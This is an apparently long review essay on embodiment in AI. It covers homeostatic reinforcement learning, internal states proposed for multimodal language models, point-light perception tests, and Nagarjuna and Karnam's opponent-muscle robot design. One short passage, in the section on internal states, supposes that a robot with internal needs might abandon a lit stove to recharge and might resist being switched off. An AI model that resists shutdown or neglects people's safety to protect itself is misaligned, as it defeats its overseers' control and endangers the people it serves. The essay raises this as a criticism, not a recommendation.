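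Engineers can imitate adaptivity more easily than autonomy. In a simulation from 2000, Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce wheeled robots that drove towards lights. He also selected for networks whose units kept their activity within a set range, and whenever a unit left its range, its connections started to change. He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which made them steer away from lights. After a long time, some of them went back to approaching lights, although none had encountered swapped sensors during evolution. The recovery is impressive, but keeping units within range does not in itself require a robot to approach lights, and the two went together because Di Paolo had selected for both. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) revisits and extends this work.

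Constitutive autonomy is much harder, and Froese and Ziemke call it the hard problem of enactive AI. They consider a fully metabolising robot impractical, if not impossible. Engineers would have to set up conditions in which an agent forms itself, and nobody has a method for doing this with an agent as capable as a household robot.

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, known for arguing that feelings inform the brain about the state of the body, made a more practical proposal. Engineers usually make robots tough, but they suggested using soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout to register strain and damage. Harm would then be a physical event in the machine, and a controller that linked it with what the cameras had just shown would learn what is dangerous for that particular body. Their article described no finished machine.

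### Internal states for language models

Damasio also co-wrote a paper on the additive version of the idea, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). It proposes giving internal states to the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which handles images as well as text. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in the journal *Neuron* on 1 April 2026. One of its five authors works at Google DeepMind.

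Kadambi and colleagues distinguish internal embodiment from external embodiment, the interaction with the world that robot builders already work on. The human brain constantly receives signals from the organs about hunger, temperature and much else, and these signals affect what a person notices and remembers. A transformer has no counterpart to these signals. It discards its activations, so nothing like fatigue can build up over a day unless other software records it.

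Kadambi and colleagues propose adding variables such as energy, heat and arousal, which would persist over time and change what counts as a reward for the model. They would also add connections from the network's later layers back to its input, and train on data that includes simulated signals from inside a body. The variables need not copy biology. UCLA Health's announcement of the paper, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body,’* gives uncertainty, processing load and confidence as examples. The proposal keeps the language model and so belongs largely to the additive view, but Kadambi and colleagues expect it to require changes to the architecture and the reinforcement learning algorithms.

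Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, also makes a safety argument in the announcement, that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. Training does penalize a language model for being confidently wrong, through a high loss. That penalty disappears once the model is in use, but a company can train a model to admit uncertainty without giving it anything like a body. Internal needs could make a robot less safe. Kadambi and colleagues propose a test in which a model has to rest or look for food even when this conflicts with its task. A kitchen robot that left a pan on a lit stove to go and recharge would do well on that test. A machine that protects its own state also has a reason to resist being switched off.

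### Dots that look like a person

Kadambi and colleagues begin their case with a perception test that uses point-light displays, which show a human body as only about a dozen dots at the joints. When the dots move, people see a person almost at once. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports that AI systems struggle with the moving dots and can mistake them for constellations.

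The preprint's demonstration used a still picture of a body with its limbs spread. Gemini 2.0 called it a constellation, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro did much better. When the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, all three models they tested on it, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did badly. This shows that the failure can happen, but one picture is little evidence of how often it does. The improvement from one version of Gemini to another suggests that ordinary training can fix at least the upright case, and Kadambi and colleagues expect better models to overcome such weaknesses.

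A larger test by some of the same researchers gives firmer evidence. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) used 228 clips made from recordings of real human movement, 158 showing one person and the rest showing people interacting. The models had to choose the right action or intention from three options, and a separate score measured how well they described the clip. On the clips of one person, the six models averaged between 34% and 41% across the scores. Random choice among three options would get 33%, and two human raters got 93%.

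This is a real weakness, at least in the models of 2025, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Each model received eight consecutive frames of 128 × 128 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of video, too short to show someone sitting down. Models are also poor at drawing such figures. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*, collected more than 45,000 votes on animations by 53 models and found that over 90% of the models could not produce a basic human figure from dots.

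It is unclear whether the lack of a body is the cause. UCLA Health's announcement attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also mentions that newborns, who have never walked, can recognise these displays. Newly hatched chicks also prefer dots that move like an animal before they have seen one. These cases suggest that some of the ability is inborn, which supports Marshall and Barron's argument for built-in structure more than it supports learning through a body. A transformer might acquire the same ability from enough examples of moving dots, and adding a simulated energy level to a model might not stop it from identifying the dots as a constellation.

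### Hunger as a formula

The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin worked out how a need can drive learning, in papers from 2011 and 2014 on what they call homeostatic reinforcement learning. Each internal variable *h* has a set point *h\**, the value at which the body works best. The drive D is the distance between the body's present state H and the set points:

D(H) = √[ Σ_i (h_i* − h_i)² ]

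An action is rewarding to the extent that it shortens this distance:

r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_(t+1))

Keramati and Gutkin's general version allows other exponents, which change how strongly a large need outweighs a small one.

If an animal has a set point of 100 for both energy and water, and its energy is at 60 and its water at 70, its drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. A meal that adds 40 units of energy lowers the drive to 30, for a reward of 20. A drink that adds 30 units of water would lower it only to 40, for a reward of 10, so the animal should eat first. If it then eats a second meal of the same size, its energy rises to 140 and the drive goes back up to 50, for a reward of −20. With a fixed reward for food, the animal would keep eating.

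This reward can go straight into the temporal-difference rule that Sutton's approach uses. An obvious worry is that the agent might learn to starve itself for the pleasure of eating afterwards. It does not pay as long as γ is below 1, because the total reward then works out as

Σ_t γ^t r_t = D(H_0) − (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t D(H_(t+1))

The starting drive D(H_0) is fixed, so the agent can raise its total only by staying closer to its set points from then on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves from a drive of zero to 50 and straight back receives −50 and then 0.9 × 50 = 45, a net loss of 5.

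Naoto Yoshida and colleagues combined this reward with deep neural networks in 2024. Their simulated agents changed their behavior according to their internal state, and a reward based on the change in drive worked better than the other definitions the team tried. In another simulation that year, Yoshida and Man found that observing a partner's state was not enough to make agents share food. They shared only when the partner's need also raised their own drive. Kadambi and colleagues cite this kind of result to support their hope that internal states can make AI kinder, but Yoshida and Man had built the link between the agents into the simulation.

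### An agent that feels where it stands

Learning what is good for the body and acting on it are separate abilities, and Pae (2026), in *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents*, tested them separately. The simulated agent moves on a grid of 15 × 15 cells and sees only the eight cells around it. Its view gets clearer towards the right. Its bodily state *u* improves near the top and worsens near the bottom:

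u′ = 0.995u − 0.002 − 0.001m + 0.05A

Here *m* is 1 if the agent has just moved and 0 if it has not, and A runs from about 0.5 in the top row to −0.5 in the bottom row. If *u* starts at zero, it ends at about 2.9 after 200 steps in the top row and about −3.4 after 200 steps in the bottom row. The agent receives only a version of *u* squeezed between 0 and 1, which would be about 0.95 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. It also gets a noisy signal of how good the four neighbouring cells are for it.

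One part of the network learns to predict how *u* would change if the agent repeated each possible action for several steps. Another training term pulls the agent's choices towards the actions with the best predicted changes. Pae calls this link conation, an old word for the readiness to act. The agent gets no external reward for reaching any place. The network also keeps a slowly changing summary of the agent's history, which is influenced by errors in predicting the body.

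Pae trained three versions 30 times each and compared them over the last 50 of 180 episodes. In a separate test, Pae lowered *u* for 20 steps and then measured how far the slow summary still differed from its normal course.

| Version | Time in the top-right zone | Time in the bottom zone | Lasting shift after the bodily shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.25 |
| Without conation | 38.4% | 14.6% | 0.19 |
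| Without the body's input to the slow summary | 70.1% | 2.2% | 0.04 |

The figures are medians, and an agent that wandered evenly would spend 11.1% of its time in the top-right zone. All three versions learned to predict the body well, so the agents without conation had the information but made little use of it. A bodily shock also changed how the agent later processed the same input, mainly when the route from the body to the slow summary was intact. Pae concludes that being affected by the body and acting on its needs depend on different mechanisms.

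The experiment is small, and during training the simulation computed the correct change in *u* for each action and supplied it as the target. An animal gets no such help and has to learn from experience what a fall or a meal does to it. The equation for *u* also doesn't slow the agent or impair its vision when *u* is low, so the only consequence of a bad state is a lower value of *u*.

### Whether a programmed need is a need

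Pae argues that the predictions of bodily change are not a disguised reward, because they concern the body rather than a score and need not affect behaviour. That is true of the predictions alone, but once conation connects them to the agent's choices, they work as a reward does, making some actions more likely because a number will go up.

The homeostatic formula faces the same objection. A programmer could rename "energy" to "points" and the agent would behave the same way. The programmer chose the set point and can reset the variable at any time. To an enactivist, this makes the need extrinsic, like the temperature set on the thermostat's dial.

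Froese and Ziemke discuss a case that Paul Bourgine and John Stewart used against this position. A robot moves about on a table and must neither stand still nor fall off the edge. Bourgine and Stewart count it as cognitive if it uses its senses to meet these conditions, even though it does not produce itself. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. Breaking the rule would be a failure by definition, but nothing would change for the robot. Their reply works against arbitrary rules but less well against the edge, since a robot that falls off a table may break whether or not a rule forbids it.

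Defenders of programmed needs can also point out that animals did not choose their own set points. Evolution fixed them, along with signals that only roughly track what the body needs. A rat will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no usable energy. If a need can be the rat's own despite this origin, a robot's need can't be ruled out just because someone designed it. On this functional view, a variable counts as a need because it directs attention, learning and choice. An engineer could also connect the variable to something physical, such as the charge in the battery that powers the robot's computer. The robot would then stop if the variable fell too low.

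Enactivists reply that a robot with a flat battery still exists and can be recharged the next day, whereas a starved rat is gone. Yet clinics keep human embryos frozen for years with their metabolism halted, and some later grow into children. Life can therefore pause, which is awkward for Jonas's claim that an organism's existence consists in its continued activity. An enactivist could answer that the embryo built itself before the pause and must do so again afterward, while the robot never builds any part of itself. That difference is clear, but whether goals depend on it remains to be shown.

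Other philosophers doubt that they do. *Living systems* contends that enactivists are not entitled to attribute goals to organisms merely because organisms and their surroundings affect each other in a particular way. Froese and Ziemke concede that self-production does not logically entail a meaningful point of view, and they ask readers to judge the idea by how well the whole theory fits together. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for standards of success in how an agent's habits of perceiving and acting fit with one another. When an infant watches someone hide a toy in a new place but reaches for it in the old one, they attribute the mistake to a clash between the infant's own goals and patterns of action. If standards can arise this way, a robot that learned by acting might have some without a metabolism.

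The variable's name does not affect a robot's behaviour, and a programmed need can already produce sensible choices between eating and drinking. But it covers only the dangers its programmer thought of. A robot that regulates its charge and temperature will do nothing about rust in its joints unless a sensor detects the rust and some variable responds to it. Man and Damasio's soft body would register many more kinds of harm, including some that nobody had listed, and an animal's body also repairs much of the damage. Animals miss some dangers too, since people cannot smell carbon monoxide. Still, a state that belongs to the body itself is harder to leave incomplete than a list of variables. This is one reason to look for that state in the materials, as Nagarjuna and Karnam do when they make the system maintain a balance between opposed elements.

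## Rebuilding on opponent pairs: the Sensation Modulating Network

Nagarjuna and Karnam build on the kind of balance that holds an elbow at an angle. Muscles can pull but cannot push, so a joint needs one on each side. The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it. When their turning forces match, the forearm stays still. It also stays still if both pull twice as hard, but the joint is then stiffer and a knock moves it less. Before they catch something heavy, people tense both sides of the arm like this, which physiologists call co-contraction. Co-contraction uses energy, and people do less of it as they get better at a movement.

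Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist Charles Sherrington showed that when nerves excite one muscle of an opposing pair, they usually make the other relax. From the 1960s, Anatol Feldman argued that the nervous system sets the angle at which the two muscles' pulls balance, rather than each muscle's activity separately, and that the arm moves to that angle. Researchers still dispute Feldman's hypothesis, but Nagarjuna and Karnam's design uses its central idea.

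Nerves regulate the heart in a similar way. Without nerve input, the heart's pacemaker cells would beat about 100 times a minute. Parasympathetic nerves slow them and sympathetic nerves speed them up, and the resting pulse is the rate at which the two influences balance. Nagarjuna and Karnam list many other pairs. Insulin lowers blood sugar and glucagon raises it. In a swimming lamprey, the left and right sides of the spinal cord take turns inhibiting each other, which bends the body from side to side. They generalise from such cases that opponent pairs organise animal bodies at every scale, and they accept that sustained contrary evidence would overturn this claim.

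It is hard to say what that evidence would look like. Most human blood vessels receive only sympathetic nerves, so they have no opposing set of nerves. But Nagarjuna and Karnam allow a structure to serve as its own opponent. In a boneless structure such as a worm or a tongue, muscles work against a volume that cannot shrink. By the same reasoning, blood pressure could count as the opponent of the vessel wall. Nearly everything that stays steady balances one thing against another, so applying the generalisation more widely makes it less informative. The design depends mainly on the muscle pair, which is the clearest case.

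### Other uses of "opponent process"

Several unrelated theories also use the language of opponent pairs. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Ewald Hering used opposed colour channels to explain why people see reddish yellows but never reddish greens. The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit applied the idea to emotion in 1974. They argued that a strong feeling triggers a slower, opposite one, which outlasts it and grows with repetition. Novice parachutists, for example, feel terror during the jump and are stunned afterwards, while experienced ones feel a little tense beforehand and elated for hours after landing. The theory also accounts for the way some drugs give less pleasure with repeated use while the withdrawal gets worse. The second feeling follows automatically from the first, and a person cannot call up both at once to hold a mood steady, whereas an arm's opposing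 muscles can work together to hold a cup still.

Neuroscientists who study learning use the term "opponent" for opposed signals in the brain. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, have a "go" pathway that promotes actions and a "no-go" pathway that suppresses them. Dopamine strengthens the "go" pathway and weakens the "no-go" pathway. Some theorists also treat serotonin as dopamine's opponent.

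There is fair evidence that such opposition helps learning. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues studied people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. Patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and patients on medication learned better from good ones. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that rewards raise dopamine and lower serotonin in one region of the mouse brain. Blunting either response alone impaired learning a little, and blunting both disrupted it severely. In a 2023 simulation by Frank and Alana Jaskir, a learner with go and no-go pathways chose better than standard reinforcement learners, especially when rewards were rare and there were many options.

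An engineer could write all of this into software. Two opposed learning signals would change the learning rule, but they could train a transformer that has no body. Nagarjuna and Karnam require a stronger kind of opposition, between physical elements that act on the same part of a body.

### From muscle to joint

They call their smallest unit a Sensation Modulator. It is a piece of tissue, or an artificial equivalent, that pulls and also reports its own state. Muscle is the model for it. Inside each muscle, small organs called spindles register how far and how fast it stretches, and receptors in the tendon register tension. Two relations define the unit:

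F = Φ(a, q, q̇), with F ≥ 0

s = Ψ(q, q̇, F)

Here F is the pulling force, a is the activation the unit receives, q is the joint's angle, q̇ is how fast the angle changes, and s is the signal the unit sends out. Φ and Ψ stand for whatever laws the material follows, so the unit could be an air-powered artificial muscle. The condition F ≥ 0 means the unit never pushes. The same angle appears in both relations because one piece of tissue both pulls and senses.

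An ordinary robot joint has a motor that turns it and a separate encoder that measures the angle. Muscle also has a partly separate sensor, because a spindle is a distinct organ with its own nerve fibres, even though it sits inside the muscle. Many walking robots, meanwhile, sense load through the motor itself, from the current it draws. The Sensation Modulator differs from an electric motor in needing a partner, because tissue that only pulls can't turn a joint both ways on its own.

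Two Sensation Modulators that pull against each other form a Coordinated Action Zone. On a simple joint, they move the angle according to

I q̈ = r(F₊ − F₋) − b q̇ − k(q − q₀)

I is the limb's resistance to being turned, q̈ is the acceleration of the joint angle, and r is the distance from the joint's centre at which the muscles pull. The term with b is friction. The last term acts as a spring, because muscles and tendons are elastic and pull the joint back towards a resting angle q₀ with stiffness k.

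Suppose the muscles pull 3 centimetres from the centre of the elbow, one with 200 newtons and the other with 150. The net turning force is 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 newton-metres. If k is 5 newton-metres per radian, the joint settles 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, from its resting angle. Pulls of 300 and 250 newtons would leave it in the same place.

### The halt and alert energy

A communication board between the two muscles passes each muscle's signal to the other. In an animal, nerves in the spinal cord could do this job. Nagarjuna and Karnam compare the board to the beam of a balance scale, which makes one pan rise when the other sinks. Unlike a rigid beam, the board can change how strongly it couples the two sides, and they expect learning to happen through these changes.

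The board has a gate, g, which is 0 during a halt and 1 otherwise. During a halt both muscles receive the same low activation:

a₊ = a₋ = a₀

When the gate is open, the board computes a drive, u, from a target angle λ:

u = K_p(λ − q) − K_d q̇

K_p sets how strongly the joint moves towards its target, and K_d brakes it. If u is positive, one muscle works and the other stays on alert:

a₊ = u, a₋ = a₀ + βE

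If u is negative, the roles swap, and the newly working muscle gets a boost:

a₋ = −u(1 + γE), a₊ = a₀ + βE

The program keeps every activation between 0 and 1. E is the alert energy, and β and γ set how much it affects the two muscles. Suppose an elbow is at rest at 0.2 radians, with a target of 0.7 and K_p = 1. The drive is 0.5, so the first muscle gets an activation of 0.5. With a₀ = 0.1, β = 0.5 and E = 0.3, the second muscle gets 0.25.

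Nagarjuna and Karnam say that the board routes signals and never originates a muscle's activation. That is hard to reconcile with a drive that follows a rule engineers have long used in servos, and with a target that comes from outside the pair. They acknowledge that the designer specifies the target, the drive and the connections between the zones. So far, the design is a servo with two motors that can only pull and some extra terms.

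The most important term for Nagarjuna and Karnam is the halt. They use "haltability" to mean the ability to hold a position actively still by setting two opposed elements against each other. A relaxed arm is also still, but it flops when someone pushes it. Their halt rule achieves less than this, because equal activations hold the joint only at the angle where the two equal pulls and the spring already cancel. If the elbow stopped 0.3 radians away, the spring would draw it back, though the heavy friction in their simulations would slow the drift. They mention that the rest of the network can shift the balance point, which would solve the problem, but the halt rule does not include this.

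Alert energy follows its own equation:

dE/dt = ρF·g − E/τ

F is the pull of the working muscle. It builds up alert energy, E, at a rate set by ρ, and E drains away over a time set by τ. Nagarjuna and Karnam describe E as the metabolic cost of holding the pair in balance, but in this equation E grows only while the board drives the joint and drains during a halt, so it behaves more like readiness left over from recent effort.

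Under a steady pull, the build-up and the drain cancel when E = ρτF. The partner's activation is then a₀ + βρτF, so it rises with the load at a slope of βρτ. With the illustrative values β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and τ = 3 seconds, the slope is 0.75. If a₀ is 0.1 and the load doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the partner's activation rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Three seconds after the load is gone, the extra 0.30 has shrunk to about 0.11. In a human arm, the triceps should tense more as the biceps lifts more, and the extra tension should fade over a few seconds once the load is gone.

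Nagarjuna and Karnam tested this by comparing a simulated joint with a version that used classical inhibition instead of their mechanism. Their joint gave a slope of 0.744, which they report as approximately equal to β × ρ × τ, while in the other version the partner's activation did not change with load. The slope follows from the same equations that the program runs, so the close match confirms that the program implements them correctly but gives no information about real muscles. Physiologists could test real muscles with electrodes on the skin, though Nagarjuna and Karnam concede that a positive result would not distinguish their theory from active inference, which also predicts it.

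In a second test, a joint resumed moving 121 to 172 milliseconds after a halt, while the classical model used for comparison took 311. The boost of 1 + γE produces this difference, and in the published equations only one of the two muscles receives it. An ordinary controller with a stronger drive would also restart sooner. A harder test would compare the design with the best conventional controller tuned for the same joint.

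### A body that maps itself

In this design, a whole body is a network of such joints. Every joint balances itself, sends its state to all the others and receives theirs. Nagarjuna and Karnam argue that the nervous system is a broadcaster and not the source of commands, pointing out that heart tissue keeps beating in a dish. They require only that every joint both contribute to the broadcast and use it, and a joint that did neither would not belong to the agent.

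Each body is built from the same kit by adding segments in a row, attaching side branches, nesting small parts inside larger ones and choosing how each joint bends. A long chain makes a worm, and four branches on an axis make a lizard. The aim is to show that one mechanism lets any of these bodies work out its own layout, called the self-model.

The mechanism depends on the spring term. When one joint of an elastic body moves, the joints beside it move a good deal and distant ones hardly at all. Each joint therefore compares its own commands with the motions that reach it from elsewhere:

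G_ij = | average over time of c_i(t) · v_j(t) |

Here c_i is the command at joint i and v_j is the motion at joint j, both rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard spread after the program has removed any movement the whole body shares. If joint 4 of a worm moves every time joint 3 twitches, G₃₄ is near 1, while G₃₇ is near 0 if joint 7 moves mostly for other reasons. Each joint's strongest partner should be its neighbour, and the list of all these partners describes the body without a central program having to fit a model to the data.

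On a chain of segments, the method identified every nearest neighbour and scored 0.89 for getting the whole order right, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.40 when the chain was rigid and 0.14 when the researchers removed the timing from the motion. On a branched body, it found all nine end points. It scored 0.99 on sheets and 0.97 on tubes. On a nested body of 36 small segments in nine blocks and three larger blocks, it scored 0.88 for the segments and 1.00 for both kinds of block. Nagarjuna and Karnam summarise these results as exact recovery on elastic bodies and chance on rigid ones. This slightly overstates both results, since 0.89 is not exact and 0.40 is well above the 0.14 scored without timing.

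The rigid comparison body was bound to do badly, because a rigid body moves as one piece and almost nothing is left to compare once the program removes the shared movement. The result therefore shows that this method needs elasticity, but not that a robot needs it to know its own shape, since robots with a central learning program have modelled rigid bodies. The more interesting result is that each joint needs only its own command and the motions it receives.

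### Telling the world from oneself

Once a body has a map of itself, it can place other things on that map. But a sensor's reading changes both when the world moves and when the body does. In 1950 the German biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published the standard treatment of this problem. They used the term reafference for sensory changes caused by the animal's own movement. Subtracting the expected reafference from the sensory signal leaves the part caused by the outside world.

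Nagarjuna and Karnam do this with a light-sensitive eye. The eye points at angle θ, the light is at angle φ, and the reading is strongest when the two match. Leaving out noise and setting the strongest reading to 1,

s = exp(−(θ − φ)² / σ²)

where σ is the width of the eye's field of view. The body knows θ through its own muscles but has only an estimate of φ. From these it predicts a reading, and the difference between the actual and the predicted reading is the residual, r.

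Suppose σ is 20 degrees, the eye points at 0 degrees and the light is at 10. The reading is 0.78. If the eye turns to 5 degrees, the reading rises to 0.94, the prediction rises by the same amount, and the residual is zero. If the eye stays at 0 and the light moves to 5 degrees, the reading also rises to 0.94, but the prediction is still 0.78 and the residual is 0.16. The same change at the sensor therefore leaves a different residual depending on whether the eye or the light moved.

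To correct its estimate, the body divides the residual by how much the reading would change for each degree the light moved. In the example, the reading changes by −0.039 per degree, so a full correction is 0.16 ÷ −0.039, or about −4.1 degrees. That moves the estimate from 10 degrees to 5.9, close to the true 5. This running estimate is the world model, and it gives the light's direction relative to the body rather than its place on a map.

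In a simulated body with one joint, movements of the world produced residuals 2.2 times as large as the body's own movements did. The ratio was still 1.58 without the predictor, so the predictor's benefit was modest. Larger bodies did better, with the corresponding ratio rising from about 14 to about 29 as the density of joints increased from 3 to 13, roughly as the square root of the density. Each joint cancels its own movement imperfectly, but averaging over many joints reduces their independent errors. When the joints did not cancel their own movement, extra sensors gave no benefit and the ratio fell as the body grew.

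Nagarjuna and Karnam contrast this with machine world models such as LeCun's, which improve with data, size and pixels. They argue that a creature perceives more finely when it has more parts it can move, and that a robot with a thousand fixed cameras would gain little. But the square-root rule is weak support for opposed muscles in particular, because averaging independent errors gives a square root in any system. Their fit also uses six data points, and its exponent of 0.49 has an uncertainty of 0.14.

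Touch gives a stricter way to separate self from world. When a person presses a finger to their own cheek, the nervous system has information about the movements of both the finger and the cheek. When they press it to a table, the nervous system has information only about the finger's movement. Nagarjuna and Karnam call the first case dual-signal, and they treat a missing second signal as the mark of a foreign thing. Contact with another person is an intermediate case, because a second set of commands exists in the other person's body, but the agent can infer only part of it from the touch.

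They tested the idea by measuring how much of the residual at one joint they could explain from the movement of its partner. On a scale where 1 means all of it, the share was 0.998 in self-contact and 0.05 when an equally large disturbance came from an unconnected source. Again, the program already had the information it needed, because it received both joints' positions. Any robot that measures its joint angles and has a model of its own geometry can work out that its left hand is touching its right. The test confirms that the distinction is workable, but making that distinction does not depend on muscles that pull against each other.

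### Stopping as attention

The residual from an unexpected change also adds to alert energy, and if it is large enough, the board immediately halts the joint until the residual falls to half the threshold. In the example, the light's movement left a residual of 0.16, so with a threshold of 0.1 the eye would stop. After the estimate moved to 5.9 degrees, the residual would be about 0.02, and the eye could move again.

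Nagarjuna and Karnam connect this sequence to an idea from Edmund Husserl, the philosopher who founded phenomenology. He held that consciousness is always consciousness of something. A person always sees or remembers something, such as a cup or a street. Nagarjuna and Karnam argue that an agent can be directed at a thing in this way only if it can stop and hold the thing in attention. Opposed elements allow co-contraction, which makes it possible to halt. Halting makes attention possible, which in turn makes directedness possible. They say they have described only the structure such directedness needs, and they leave open whether any experience goes with it.

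A thermostat is the obvious counterexample, as it was for the enactivists, because it also holds a state and corrects errors. Nagarjuna and Karnam answer that a thermostat does nothing else and spends no energy on regulating. Their agent spends energy to halt against an ongoing rhythm, can be interrupted by a surprise, and later returns to the same object. They think the combination of these features distinguishes it from a thermostat, and that an agent lacking any one of them is closer to a servo.

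In the simulation, a body with two independent sides met an object on its left. The left side held the object for up to 1.51 seconds and returned to the same hold about five times. The right side, which had no object, never held anything. A foil that produced only rhythmic movement stayed in contact for 0.26 seconds. This shows that the halt works as designed, but the foil had no means of holding on, so it could not have matched the left side. A servo programmed to stop on contact, hold and come back would have passed all three measures. To exclude such a servo, Nagarjuna and Karnam would have to rely on the alert energy the hold uses, which in the simulation is a number in a program. The dispute about whether a programmed need counts as a need therefore applies to alert energy too.

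Their paper concedes part of this, saying that the agent's survival does not yet depend on what it does, and refers the matter to their simulation software. The software's documentation, smn-lab, describes an experiment in which a simulated animal moves, spends energy and eats. It dies at about 120 seconds without food, but is still alive at 180 seconds when there is food that grows back. In another experiment, the animal's map fades wherever it has not been lately, so it can starve if the map fades at a bad rate. These experiments are closer to what the enactivists asked for, though a programmer still decided what counts as death.

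Nagarjuna and Karnam define an object by several qualities that vary together at the same place. Resistance to a push is not enough, because a single sense detects only one quality, such as hardness. Someone who presses a bread roll feels it give and sees it dent at the same moment, and those changes go together however hard they press. With M senses that each distinguish two values, an agent could tell apart up to 2^M kinds of thing, so three senses would give up to eight kinds and a fourth would double that limit. The actual number may be lower because real qualities often go together.

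The researchers have not demonstrated this step. An early version of their simulation used features they had defined by hand, and they do not count it as evidence. Even if the step worked, it would let an agent identify only kinds of object. To know that the cup on the table is the same one that was there yesterday, not an identical one, an agent has to keep track of places over time, which the researchers leave to later work.

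### Longer chains and the missing upper half

Animals also coordinate many joints, and Nagarjuna and Karnam describe this with an equation for linked rhythms. Each joint has a phase p, its position in a repeating cycle:

dp_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(p_j − p_i − L_ij) + h_i

ω_i is the joint's natural pace, K_ij is the strength of its link to a neighbour, and L_ij is the lag the two should keep. If the neighbour gets too far ahead, the sine is positive and the joint speeds up. In a swimming fish these small adjustments produce a wave that runs down the body. The last term, h_i, is the input from the joint's board.

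Four kinds of behaviour correspond to four kinds of input. With no input, the rhythm runs by itself, as breathing does during sleep. An input that stops the cycle produces a pattern the animal can halt. An input that adapts timing and links to the situation produces skills such as walking on rough ground, tying a knot or speaking. The fourth kind is any of these actions that leaves a trace others can perceive, such as a gesture, a spoken word or a mark on paper. Nagarjuna and Karnam place grammar in the third and fourth kinds, because only actions an agent can pause and rearrange could be recombined like words.

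They have built only the first two. The model contains nothing like a sentence or a plan, and it estimates the light's position with a single number that each update overwrites. They agree that reasoning requires parts that recombine, but they postpone an account of those parts, along with the mathematics of large networks, including whether such a network would be stable. An engineer building a kitchen robot this way would have to work out that mathematics before the robot could stand up. The proposal also lacks what existing systems do best, since transformers already handle language and long plans.

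The software also leaves some important choices to the programmer. According to smn-lab's *Concepts*, the simulated animal senses distance with whiskers and records what it finds in an occupancy map, a grid that marks which places are blocked. Roboticists have used such grids since the 1980s. The animal builds its grid around its own body and from its own sense of how far it has moved, with no outside information on its position. But because the programmer built in the grid, the experiments can show how the wiring between the senses and the muscles affects the quality of the map, not that a map arises from opposed muscles.

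smn-lab also gives a practical reason for opposition, which is that a body whose drives can only pull forward cannot turn on the spot. With one drive pulling forward and one back, it can. A wheelchair does the same with two reversible wheels, so the reason applies to bodies that are already restricted to pulling.

Nagarjuna and Karnam present their simulations as existence proofs. They claim that the equations can produce the behaviour described, not that animals work this way. The comparison models are all variants of the same small simulated bodies, or simple rhythm generators and controllers. No simulation includes a transformer, so the results do not directly show whether a transformer with a robot body would fall short.

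### Snapshots and streams

Their separate argument about transformers concerns where meaning comes from. They identify a snapshot, which is all that a situation means to an agent at one moment, with the state of the agent's whole body. It is private because nobody has direct access to anyone else's body. Someone who smells gas in the kitchen cannot pass that state on. They can only say "turn off the stove", one word after another. The words change the listener's snapshot, and the listener then acts or answers. Nagarjuna and Karnam stress that the listener reconstructs a meaning from the words rather than receiving one.

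A transformer takes part in the same exchange. A prompt changes its activations and it returns a stream of its own, which is why talking to it can feel like talking to a person. But it draws on other people's streams, whereas a person draws on a body that has pulled, pushed and stopped. Nagarjuna, writing as gnowgi, describes the two as the same arrangement in opposite directions. People start in a physical habitat and work towards the "memetat", his coinage for the shared world of words, records and conventions, while language models start in the memetat and can at best work back towards the habitat.

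That is close to the view of Pezzulo and colleagues, who also want a model of the world to come before words. But they point to animals' learning in general as the source of that model, whereas Nagarjuna and Karnam point to the physical body. Nagarjuna and Karnam extend the criticism to systems that learn from pictures. An image generator can produce a convincing picture of a kitchen without ever having touched one. It learned from photographs other people took, much as a language model learns from sentences other people wrote.

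The privacy of the snapshot is open to dispute. Many philosophers of language hold that a word's meaning consists in how people use it. If so, meaning was public from the start, and a system trained on trillions of words has learned much of it. Nagarjuna and Karnam acknowledge that they contradict this view and postpone their defence. They do say that a written mark means nothing to an agent that lacks the bodily skill to read it. Transformers are a difficult case for that claim, since they follow written instructions well without that skill. Nagarjuna and Karnam can reply that a transformer has only mastered the text's form, but then they need a test that separates this mastery from understanding.

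They leave that work to a companion paper by Nagarjuna, which they list as forthcoming. He has been developing it for the Okinawa conference, and it has the same title as his Substack post, *Snapshots and Streams*. The paper is also meant to explain how to measure the feature they propose separates animals from transformers, a body of opposed elements that reconfigures in use.

Some existing robots fall between the two descriptions. DayDreamer's four-legged robot learned its world model from its own falls and recoveries, so its knowledge of movement did not come from anyone's words or cameras. But it has an ordinary electric motor at each joint and no opposed muscles. If its world model counts as a snapshot of its own, then learning from one's own movement is what matters, and engineers could add that to today's robots by changing how they train them. If it does not count, Nagarjuna and Karnam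 have to explain what opposed muscles would add to the knowledge of a robot that has already learned to walk from its own falls.

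## Whether understanding needs a body

People who argue over what muscles or falls add to a robot's knowledge assume that thinking requires some bodily contact with the world. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects that assumption. If he is right, a transformer could understand what it reads even if it were physically clumsy, and a body could give it physical skill but would not be necessary for thought.

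### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) rejects the claim that thought requires senses. Many critics of language models rely on this claim to argue that the models do not think because they have no senses. Chalmers counts the sense of one's own body as a sense, and he says his case also works against the claim that thought requires the capacity for movement.

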